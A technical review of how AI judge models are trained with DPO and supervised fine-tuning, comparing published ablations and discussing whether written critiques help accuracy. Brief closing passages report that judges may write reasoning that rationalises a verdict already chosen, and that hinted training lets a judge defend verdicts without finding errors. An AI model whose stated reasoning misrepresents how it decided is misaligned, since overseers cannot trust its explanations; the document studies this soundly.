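Preference training can do harm by making the chosen answer less likely and its opposite more likely. A very small experiment trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. A more realistic test used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4%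 to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts in the datasets, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals, so training kept pushing down one refusal in favour of another.

Their explanation is that the two outputs are too similar from the model's point of view. Before each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and predicts the next token from it. If two outputs have similar embeddings, an update that makes one less probable tends to pull the other down as well. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score that they call CHES, which in simplified notation is

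$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - H_c \cdot H_c$$

where $H_c$ is the sum of the embeddings over all positions in the chosen output, $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected output, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that the rejected output overlaps strongly with the chosen one. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores lost more probability on their chosen outputs, and in the groups with the lowest scores the chosen outputs gained.

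Similar wording is weak evidence that error-detection pairs are vulnerable to displacement. One model writes both judgements about the same two answers, usually in the same format, and Pal and colleagues (2024) had blamed displacement on pairs that differ by only a few edits. However, Razin and colleagues report that edit distance did not predict displacement in their experiments. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response also tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals, and error-detection pairs may resemble the former because their verdicts are always opposite. But scores were often high where the rejected output was longer than the chosen one, which could easily happen with judgements. Yu and colleagues did not publish the probabilities of their chosen judgements during training, so it is unclear how much displacement plain DPO would have caused in RISE-Judge.

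Later work confirms that the effect extends beyond the training examples and persists during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on held-out test data. In one setting in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 36% of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every epoch up to the fourth. A modified loss reduced this share to under 2%.

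Lowering the probability of correct outputs does the most harm in tasks with few right answers, because the lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies had found that DPO made models worse. The same probably applies to critiques, since a faulty solution to a mathematics problem may contain only one decisive error and a critique can go wrong in many ways.

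### Adding a supervised term

The usual remedy is to add the supervised loss on the chosen judgement, so that training also raises its probability directly. Yu and colleagues write

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{NLL}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NLL} = \mathbb{E}_{(inst,\,j_c)\sim D}\big[-\log P_\theta(j_c \mid inst)\big]$$

where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood and $\alpha$, which is 0.2 for RISE-Judge, sets the weight of the added term. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the term helps keep the chosen text probable in absolute terms, where DPO alone only makes it more probable relative to the rejected text.

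In both examples above, the DPO part of the loss falls by 0.22. When the chosen judgement gains 2 nats, the added term also falls, by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the total loss falls by 0.62. When the chosen judgement loses 10 nats, the added term rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the total loss rises by 1.78. Training that reduces the total loss will therefore avoid the second outcome.

The added term in RISE-Judge comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024). They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. One round of training with the added term gave 73.1% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. The chosen solutions became more probable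 during training with the added term, whereas they became less probable under plain DPO.

In a comparison especially relevant to two-stage judges, they also ran plain DPO on a model already fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. The chosen solutions then lost even more probability, and accuracy was 60.3%. Supervised training beforehand therefore did not replace the supervised term during DPO. RISE-Judge's second stage also starts from a fine-tuned model, but that model was trained on GPT-4o's judgements of easier cases, not on the chosen judgements.

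Pang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the model on correct solutions only made both correct and incorrect solutions more probable, and the incorrect ones remained almost as probable as the correct ones.

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to compare between papers. Pang and colleagues set it to 1 but divide the added term by the length of the solution, whereas the formula for RISE-Judge has no such division. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen judgement with a strength of $\beta \times 0.5 = 0.05$. RISE-Judge's added term, as printed, has a strength of 0.2, four times as much. For a text of 300 tokens, Pang and colleagues' term has a strength of 1/300, a fifteenth as much as DPO. Yu and colleagues call their weight small, which is accurate if their code divides by length, as many implementations do. If the code follows the printed formula,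 the second stage includes a good deal more imitation training, this time on the judge's own correct judgements.

Adding a supervised term doesn't ensure that the chosen outputs become much more probable. In an experiment in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which also used a supervised term, the scaled change for chosen outputs stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while the change for rejected outputs fell to −14.2. Nearly all the learning went into making rejected outputs less probable. A judge trained with the same result would learn more about which critiques to avoid than about which to write.

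Choosing better pairs may also work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by adding a supervised term to their refusal training. Using plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further. The added term is simple, though, and is still used. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it outperformed plain DPO.

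### Pairs made with hints

Con-J, from Ye and colleagues, has no separate supervised fine-tuning stage. DPO starts from the chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with the supervised loss added at a weight of only one millionth, so at any ordinary value of $\beta$ the training is almost pure DPO.

The model writes eight judgements of each pair of answers, each with a rationale and the number of the better answer. If four judgements are right and four are wrong, they make four preference pairs. Judgements without a verdict count as rejected, so this training also teaches the format. *JURIST* (2026) does the same for judges of computer code, rejecting both format errors and wrong choices.

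When all eight judgements agree, RISE-Judge's procedure gets no pair from the case. Ye and colleagues address this with a method they call hint-driven sampling. They tell the model that one answer is better and ask it to explain why, then do the same for the other answer. This yields one judgement for each verdict, and the one that matches the true preference becomes the chosen judgement in the pair. Training then uses the ordinary instruction without the hint. Ye and colleagues introduce the method as a remedy for unanimous samples, but their published algorithm adds a hinted pair for every case.

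Hints make every case usable, including those the model always gets wrong, and they can raise accuracy substantially. Con-J's accuracy on creative writing was 72.4% with hints and 61.3% without them. But a model that has been given the verdict can defend it with any plausible complaint about the rejected answer, without finding the decisive error. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed this shortcut when they gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer. In Con-J, both critiques in a hinted pair are written to defend a given verdict, so the pair may teach the model which verdict is right without teaching it a sound way to reach it.

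### Pairs without critiques, and judging in reverse

SFR-Judge, from Wang and colleagues, uses far more data, with 680,000 pairs. They cover three kinds of evaluation: rating one answer, comparing two, and deciding whether an answer meets a requirement. Like Con-J, SFR-Judge starts from models that already follow instructions and combines the supervised and DPO losses in a single stage. (The published formula omits the logarithms from the DPO part, but the standard form is clearly what they intend.)

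About 70% of the pairs contain full judgements. A teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes 20 judgements for each case, and Wang and colleagues use the verdicts to select the chosen ones. They did not check whether the teacher's critiques were consistent with its verdicts. They still describe the chosen judgements as nearly ideal, and give this as their reason for adding the supervised loss.

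Another 15% are the same pairs with the critiques removed and an instruction to give only the verdict. Only a few tokens in a long judgement determine the verdict, and Wang and colleagues were concerned that the rest would dilute the training signal. Removing the critiques focuses the signal on the verdict. They found that these pairs improved the judge's comparisons even when it wrote critiques during testing. However, the pairs can't teach the judge to write critiques that identify errors, because they contain no critiques.

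The remaining 15% reverse the task. The model receives the question and a correct judgement, and must reconstruct the answer or answers that the judgement describes. The original text is the chosen output, and an attempt by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the rejected one. This is meant to teach the judge what kind of answer earns a particular criticism. A critique rarely contains enough detail to recover an answer exactly, so the chosen text is better than any reconstruction is likely to be.

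SFR-Judge comes in three sizes. Only the largest starts from the same model as the teacher, so the full judgements it trains on are effectively its own outputs. The 8- and 12-billion-parameter versions learn from another model's judgements, and still did better on average than GPT-4o across seven sets of comparisons. A judge evidently does not need to train on its own outputs when the dataset is this large and varied, although Wang and colleagues did not test whether doing so would have worked better.

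### Plans, and a second round of sampling

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EvalPlanner, which divides the critique into two parts. The judge first writes an evaluation plan based on the question alone, then applies it to the two answers and gives a verdict. If a question asks for two facts about a restaurant, for example, the plan is to check that both are present, that they match the source text and that the answer includes nothing else.

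For each question, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four with the answers in each order. The resulting 40 judgements are again sorted into chosen and rejected by their verdicts. Sampling in both orders is meant to teach the judge to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. RISE-Judge checks GPT-4o's judgements for this kind of consistency in its first stage, but sorts its own samples by correctness alone.

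In the formula that defines these pairs, the chosen and rejected judgements share a plan but execute it differently. Because both judgements begin with the same plan, it cancels out of the DPO loss. Training therefore concentrates on the execution, where the judge finds or misses the error, and DPO can improve the plans only indirectly. Elsewhere, Saha and colleagues describe training on judgements that differ in both plan and execution, which would teach planning as well.

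EvalPlanner follows the same order of stages as RISE-Judge, but no stronger teacher writes its first-stage examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model samples judgements on 5,000 questions, and supervised fine-tuning uses one correct judgement per question. A round of DPO then trains the model on pairs from the same questions. The improved model writes new judgements for about 17,000 further questions, and a second round of DPO trains on those.

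Sampling new pairs from the updated model seems to help judge training more than adding pairs of the same kind. EvalPlanner scored 92.3 on RewardBench after one round on 5,000 pairs and 92.5 after one round on all 22,000. Two rounds on the same total, with the later pairs sampled from the updated model, gave 93.9. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since each round could run for up to 1,000 updates. Pang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, where doubling the pairs in one round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, and a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%. Their third and fourth rounds added 3.1 and 0.5 points, so the benefit of fresh samples from a fixed set of questions also shrinks.

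## What does each stage add to accuracy?

Researchers estimate what a training stage adds by leaving it out and comparing the results, a test called an ablation. In the published ablations of judges, DPO usually adds several points of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning adds anything from almost nothing to most of the total gain, depending on the starting model and the kind of judging.

### RISE-Judge without one of its stages

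Yu and colleagues compared four versions of their 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Judge training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT only | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DPO only | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT, then DPO | 92.7 |

Unlike the Base model, the Instruct model had already received extensive training as a chat assistant from its developers, so a comparison isolates the effect of one stage only if the starting model stays the same. Two comparisons do this, and both measure DPO, which added 4.8 points to the Instruct model and 5.0 points to the fine-tuned Base model.

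Nothing in the table measures supervised fine-tuning in the same way. The 0.9 points between 91.8 and 92.7 don't isolate its contribution, because those two judges also differ in everything the Instruct model learnt from its developers. A fair test would need a score for the untrained Base model, or a run that put the Instruct model through both stages, and Yu and colleagues published neither. The first stage may have added a great deal to the Base model, since its 20,000 examples were enough to make that model about as good a judge as the Instruct model.

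The DPO-only judge may also have benefited from the first stage. Yu and colleagues took the data for a related set of runs "from the same batch", and the first-stage judge had written the DPO pairs in that batch. If they did the same here, the Instruct model was trained on judgements whose format and thoroughness came from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who skipped the first stage entirely would have to sample pairs from the Instruct model, and the resulting judge could score below 91.8.

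The differences of 0.7 and 0.9 points in the table could also be due to which pairs happen to be in the test. If each score were the share of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs judged correctly, its standard error would be 0.5 to 0.6 points, which is large enough to explain those differences but not the gains of about 5 points from DPO. Yu and colleagues give one score per version, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

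About half of the overall improvement comes from reasoning, where the untrained Instruct model scored 87.5 and the finished judge scored 98.8. Scores also rose from 76.1 to 83.3 on hard chat and from 87.7 to 91.9 on safety. Both models scored 96.6 on ordinary chat.

### How much data does each stage need?

Yu and colleagues also tested all 12 combinations of 0, 10,000 or 20,000 first-stage examples with 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 DPO pairs. Scores generally rose as either amount grew, but going from 20,000 to 40,000 DPO pairs made little difference. They concluded that 20,000 of each was the best choice.

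That conclusion is better supported for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. No run used more than 20,000 first-stage examples, so the grid doesn't test whether more would have helped. Comparing 0 with 10,000 examples is also misleading, because the runs with no first-stage examples start from the Instruct model and the others start from the Base model.

The levelling off may also depend on which version of the model the pairs are sampled from. EvalPlanner, too, gained little from extra pairs within one round, but it gained more from pairs sampled from the updated model. A judge that has stopped improving on one batch of its own judgements may therefore still improve on a new batch sampled after the update.

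Yu and colleagues compared data amounts on RewardBench, the same test they used for their main result, so the final score of 92.7 is probably a little too high. They did not repeat this comparison or the stage ablation for their 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Ablations that keep the starting model fixed

Ye and colleagues trained every version of Con-J from the same chat model. They used private collections of human preferences, with about 120,000 comparisons for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One version learnt only to imitate correct judgements:

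| Version of Con-J | Writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full version | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone added between 0.8 and 1.8 points of accuracy. The full version, which includes DPO, scored higher than fine-tuning alone by 17.8 points on writing, 20.8 on mathematics and 6.6 on code, all statistically significant differences. DPO was still well ahead without the hinted pairs, in which the model defends a verdict given to it in advance.

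This is strong evidence that the rejected judgements matter, but weaker evidence about the first stage of RISE-Judge. The correct judgements in Con-J's training came from the model itself, whereas RISE-Judge imitates GPT-4o. Con-J's imitation training was also done instead of DPO rather than before it.

SFR-Judge's smaller versions had a stronger model as their teacher. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version with the supervised loss alone and compared it with the normal version, which also uses the DPO loss:

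| Kind of judging | Untrained | Supervised loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers (accuracy) | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | 82.4 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| Marking one answer (correlation with reference marks) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement in scoring single answers but did little for comparisons and yes-or-no questions. This makes sense because a judge has to learn how good an answer must be to earn a 3 or a 4, and examples can teach that convention directly. Comparing two answers mainly requires noticing what is wrong with them.

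Wang and colleagues ran most of the tests with the answers in both orders and reported the better of the two results, which inflates the score of a judge that favours one position. The score of the untrained starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also depends heavily on the prompt. It averaged 53.2 with RewardBench's default prompt and between 71.2 and 71.6 with three others. An ablation that used the default prompt for the untrained model would have overstated the gain from training by 18 points.

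Some of this sensitivity to the prompt may come from format. The untrained 12-billion-parameter model averaged above 71 with two of the prompts but only 27.5 with another, because it often failed to give its verdict in the required form. The trained judge scored 81.6 with the same style of prompt. Some of the measured gain from training can therefore come from giving verdicts in a readable form, which is useful but doesn't mean the judge finds more errors.

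DPO's contribution also depends on which model writes the rejected judgements. For an earlier version of SFR-Judge-8B, Wang and colleagues compared rejected judgements from the 70-billion-parameter teacher with ones from an 8-billion-parameter model. With the teacher's, the judge's average accuracy was 78.8 instead of 77.6, and it gave the same verdict in both response orders on 85.9% of pairs instead of 80.7%. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably more plausible, so the judge has to learn finer distinctions to reject them.

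### Accuracy and consistency

Sun and colleagues show the effect of each stage more clearly, because they tested two models before training, after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. The tests used about 2,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. Training used about 10,000 examples in the first stage and 8,000 pairs in the second.

The reported results include position-consistent accuracy and how often the judge picks the same answer in both orders. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that changes its choice when the answers are swapped must be right in exactly one order. The other columns below can therefore be calculated from these two figures, assuming that every verdict was readable. The last column averages accuracy over the two orders.

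| Model and training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 45.2 | 38.8 | 16.0 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 54.1 | 32.4 | 13.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and DPO | 60.0 | 25.8 | 14.2 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.6 | 32.1 | 14.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 53.8 | 31.5 | 14.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT and DPO | 62.9 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 72.2 |

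Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 8.9 of the 14.8 points that Llama gained in position-consistent accuracy, but only 0.2 of the 9.3 points that Qwen gained. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.1 points, so supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on Qwen by this measure.

Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen's accuracy more even between the two answer orders but did not make it a better judge overall. Its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.5% with the answers in their original order, but its accuracy in the reverse order, inferred from the figures, fell from 74.1% to 70.6%. A test in the original order alone would have suggested that the first stage made Qwen a better judge.

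The second stage, DPO, raised average accuracy by about 2.6 points for both models, much less than it raised position-consistent accuracy (5.9 points for Llama and 9.1 for Qwen). It mainly made verdicts more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped. The share of pairs on which Qwen changed its choice fell by 12.9 points. The share it judged correctly in both orders rose by 9.1 points, but the share it judged wrongly in both orders also rose, by 3.8 points.

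About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs contain two judgements with the same correct verdict, ranked by the quality of their critiques, so these gains don't come only from choosing correct verdicts over wrong ones.

### When does the first stage help?

The source of the examples may explain why the two models responded so differently. For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled three judgements from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, then selected the best for supervised fine-tuning. Qwen was therefore probably training on its own judgements much of the time, as Con-J did, while all of Llama's examples came from other models. But Qwen was also the better judge to begin with and had less to gain from basic instruction, which could also explain the difference, and no run separates the two explanations.

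Results by subject show a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's position-consistent accuracy on multilingual requests from 44.3% to 60.0%. It lowered Qwen's on science and engineering questions from 53.1% to 49.4%, and DPO then raised it to 55.0%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 160 science and engineering questions. If so, the drop is six questions and could easily be chance.

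SFR-Judge also improved less when its training examples came from its own starting model. Training raised the average comparison score by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, but by only 3.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to this overlap, but the larger model had less room to improve because it started with a higher score, 80.8.

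Another of their experiments supports the idea that earlier judge training can make DPO more effective. They trained two starting models on the same 12,500 comparisons to judge answers based on supplied documents. The judge built on SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6% on a specialised test, while the best one built on the ordinary Llama chat model scored 45.2%. This 10-point gap is larger than any plausible effect of the first stage in RISE-Judge. However, SFR-Judge's earlier training had used 680,000 pairs and both losses, so a short stage of supervised fine-tuning might provide only a small part of that advantage.

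### Why imitation may not be enough

The supervised loss gives little weight to whether the judge is right. Let $v$ be the verdict at the end of a judgement $j$. The loss on that judgement then splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\log P_\theta(j \mid inst) = -\log P_\theta(v \mid inst) - \log P_\theta(j \mid v, inst)$$

Here $P_\theta(v \mid inst)$ is the total probability of all judgements that end in verdict $v$. If $v$ is correct, this is how often the judge would be right on that question when sampling from its own probabilities. The second part is the loss from this particular wording compared with every other judgement that reaches the same verdict.

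A judge that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy on a question lowers its loss on the verdict from 0.69 to 0.11 nats, a drop of about 0.6. Predicting the teacher's wording slightly better, by 0.1 nats per token over a 300-token critique, lowers the loss on the critique by 30 nats, about 50 times as much.

The same arithmetic explains how imitation can make wrong judgements more probable. Suppose a correct and an incorrect judgement share nearly all their phrases, and training raises the log-probability of those phrases by 30 nats without helping the judge decide between the verdicts. Both judgements then become more probable by 30 nats, and judgements worded in other ways become less probable. The loss falls sharply, but accuracy does not change.

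The difference in log-probability that DPO works on splits in the same way:

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(j_c)}{P_\theta(j_r)} = \log\frac{P_\theta(v_c)}{P_\theta(v_r)} + \log\frac{P_\theta(j_c \mid v_c)}{P_\theta(j_r \mid v_r)}$$

where $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the verdicts of the chosen and rejected judgements, and every probability is conditional on the instruction. Shared gains in wording cancel out, and other differences in wording should largely average out over many pairs, but the verdict ratio favours the truth in every pair.

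Measurements during training confirm that supervised fine-tuning can make wrong outputs more likely. Pang and colleagues saw this in mathematics and suggested that training needs to include incorrect solutions to prevent it. Andrei (2024), in *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, reported the same pattern in judges at Atla, which builds them. Supervised fine-tuning made both accurate and inaccurate judgements more likely, while a loss that combined it with DPO made accurate judgements more likely and inaccurate ones less likely.

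Imitation can also teach a model to use phrases in the wrong context. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from its training answer to another, or keep repeating simple phrases. A judge could likewise report a "calculation error" that isn't there because the phrase is common in its training critiques. After its first stage of training, RISE-Judge similarly listed a correct statement about 2004 as an error.

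This argument does not fully explain Con-J's results. The model wrote Con-J's training examples itself, so it had no teacher's style to copy, and supervised fine-tuning still added less than 2 points. Some of the correct judgements were probably right by chance, which would make them less useful for training, but DPO used judgements of the same kind and improved accuracy far more. The most likely explanation is the one Pang and colleagues proposed, that a model learns more when it is also trained on examples of what to avoid.

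More contrast isn't always better, though. DPO tends to make even the chosen outputs less probable, and Ren and Sutherland attribute part of this to a "squeezing effect", which appears when DPO runs for too long on outputs the model didn't generate itself. Once a rejected output is very improbable, lowering its probability further teaches the model little and can shift probability towards whatever output was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the downward push only once the rejected output is that improbable.

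### Do the stages need to be separate?

A judge can also learn from both losses in a single stage, as SFR-Judge does. At Atla, Andrei trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the supervised loss alone, DPO alone and the two combined, then tested the three judges on four benchmarks. The combined loss gave the best RewardBench score, 81.96%. Its marks also correlated best with the reference marks, averaging 0.49, compared with 0.43 for each of the other two judges. DPO alone scored highest on the PreferenceCollection test, at 98.89%.

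The results were less favourable on BiGGen-Bench, a test unlike the training data, where the combined loss beat supervised fine-tuning but scored slightly below the untrained model. In a larger experiment, a 70-billion-parameter judge trained only by supervised fine-tuning likewise improved on tests that resembled its training data but did worse overall than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on others. The larger experiment is weaker evidence than the published ablations because its results come from a company blog post that gives only some of the scores.

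Atla then used the combined loss for a judge that it released in January 2025. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a single stage on 577,000 examples. The model's RewardBench score rose from 75.0 to 89.1, and its average across three kinds of judging rose from 0.660 to 0.756. However, its accuracy at comparing long answers to complex questions fell from 73.0% to 68.8%. The paper does not test the two losses separately, so it does not show how much each contributes.

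Single-stage training can produce judges about as accurate as the two-stage recipe. On RewardBench, Selene Mini scored 89.1 and SFR-Judge-8B scored 88.7, compared with 88.2 for the two-stage, 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge. But RISE-Judge was trained on 73,000 examples, about an eighth as many as Selene Mini and a ninth as many as SFR-Judge. This fits Yu and colleagues' claim that separate stages reduce the amount of data needed, but the three judges also differ in their starting models, data sources and how strictly their developers filtered the data. None of these groups trained the same model on the same data both in two stages and with the combined loss.

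## What goes wrong when a judge must reason before its verdict?

Both stages of the RISE-Judge recipe train a model to write its critique before its verdict. This order lets the judge look for errors before it decides, but it also means that nearly all the text it learns to write is critique, and that the verdict follows from text that may be irrelevant or wrong.

### A few words carry the verdict

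Wang and colleagues, who built SFR-Judge, illustrate the problem with a short critique of two answers about technology at work. According to the critique, both answers follow the instruction, B is more detailed and A lacks B's depth. Only a few words in the critique determine the verdict, but the training signal is spread over all of them.

DPO suffers less from this than supervised fine-tuning, because shared wording tends to cancel out, but it doesn't escape the problem. Suppose that both judgements are 300 tokens long, and that training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 nats and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount. The total gap is then

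$$300 \times 0.05 + 300 \times 0.05 = 30 \text{ nats}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 30 nats reduces the pair's influence on training to about a tenth of its original level. But if the verdict is one token long, it has contributed only 0.1 of those 30 nats, so the model has learnt to tell the two texts apart mostly by their wording.

The critique also tends to reveal the verdict before the judge states it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to measure a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of its verdict words. The judge had to fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field, so the reasoning already contained the decision and the verdict word only repeated it. Because the verdict word is so easy to predict from the critique, training on it probably teaches the model little about the answers themselves.

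Wang and colleagues' remedy is to include verdict-only pairs in SFR-Judge's training data. Without these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on comparisons fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though it wrote critiques during the test. Leaving out the equally numerous answer-reconstruction pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the 4.6-point drop.

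The verdict-only pairs account for 4.6 of the 7.7 points that the full version gained over training with the supervised loss alone. They mattered much less for other kinds of judging. Without them, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 1.1 points, and marks for single answers correlated just as well with the reference marks. RISE-Judge's published recipe has no verdict-only pairs, and adding them might improve it too.

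### When the critique adds no accuracy

Because SFR-Judge has practised giving verdicts with and without critiques, the same trained model can be a test of what the critiques contribute. Each cell below gives the score with critiques, then without:

| SFR-Judge | Comparing two answers (accuracy) | Yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | Marking one answer (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 81.0, 80.1 | 85.4, 85.0 | 0.68, 0.58 |
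| 12 billion | 81.5, 81.0 | 84.1, 84.0 | 0.70, 0.63 |
| 70 billion | 84.3, 83.6 | 85.6, 85.6 | 0.76, 0.67 |

Writing a critique improved the judge's performance by less than a point on comparisons and barely at all on yes-or-no questions, but it clearly helped the judge score single answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a second answer gives the judge something to measure the first against. With only one answer, the judge has to compare it with a general standard, which people also find slower and harder.

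Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that a version of Con-J trained to give verdicts without critiques did about as well on ordinary mathematics tests as the version with critiques. They suggest that the answers being judged often already contain step-by-step reasoning, so the judge has less need to write its own.

The critiques helped when the training data contained a misleading pattern. Ye and colleagues took pairs of answers to mathematics problems, in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, and planted a pattern in some of them. In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in a more conversational format and the wrong answer in a more formal one. In another, it lengthened the correct answer with a paraphrase that added no information. The adversarial test reversed the pattern, so a judge that relied on format or length would choose the wrong answer.

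The judge without critiques did significantly worse on this test than the judge with them once more than about 20% of the training pairs contained the format pattern. For length, the threshold was about 33%. The two versions remained comparable on the unaltered test, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the difference.

Ye and colleagues explain this by splitting the training loss into one part for the verdict and another for the critique. The planted pattern can predict the verdict but is much less useful for predicting a critique that points out a calculation error. Training on the critique therefore pulls the model towards features of the answer that matter. Dividing training between the two also weakens the signal about the verdict, which is a disadvantage when the preference labels reward the right things but protects the judge when an accidental pattern also predicts those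 labels. However, the experiment covers only mathematics and two artificial patterns, and real preference data may mislead a judge in ways that also affect its critiques.

### Which judgements need reasoning?

Some recent models can either answer directly or first write out a long passage of reasoning, often called thinking. This allows researchers to compare the two ways of judging without changing the model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with every pair in both orders. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

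| RewardBench section | Without thinking | With thinking | Computation with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.5 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.5 times |

Thinking also made the judge more consistent. In a separate test on 1,000 examples, it gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 83.4% without thinking. But thinking didn't help enough when the model was too weak for the task. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scored below chance on hard chat both with thinking (46.6%) and without it (44.5%).

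On safety, a written list of criteria was more effective than thinking. It raised the 4-billion-parameter judge to 95.3%, using about a quarter more computation than the plain prompt. Reasoning can't supply a rule that the judge doesn't know, and Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety judgements depend on a policy, such as what counts as a proper refusal.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same division with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check steps. It did little for safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined, reasoning was redundant when the better answer was obvious and harmful when it introduced irrelevant considerations.

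*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) appears to contradict this. It asked 16 small models whether solutions were correct, allowing either 10 tokens for a bare verdict or 8,192 for reasoning. In mathematics, the bare verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways, probably because the judges had the reference answer and could often just compare two numbers. A judge on RewardBench or JudgeBench has no reference answer and must find the mistake itself. On general tasks, reasoning was better for 8 of the 13. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

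Stronger judges tend to need written reasoning less. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges give verdicts without reasoning first, Qwen3-30B's consistency on the harder questions worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models, stayed consistent. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of answers about images, also found that thinking helped smaller models more. For a larger Qwen model, thinking improved judgements of reasoning tasks but slightly worsened those of open-ended ones.

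Most of these models had learnt to reason by solving problems and had no special training as judges. SFR-Judge, which was trained as a judge, lost less than a point on comparisons without critiques. The large gains from thinking in models without such training may therefore overstate how much a critique helps a model that has learnt to judge directly.

### Arguing for a verdict already chosen

A critique written before the verdict can still play no part in the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple linear measurement of a language model's internal activity, taken before the model had written any reasoning, could predict its final answer. Pushing the activity in the measured direction could change the answer. When this made the model answer wrongly, its reasoning sometimes relied on false premises, or on true ones that didn't support the conclusion. The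 experiments used general question-answering rather than judging.

Some evidence suggests that judges do this too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered labels in the information given to judges of summaries, and found that the judges' explanations often rationalised the altered label. A structured prompt for the reasoning reduced the effect. But the study covered only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

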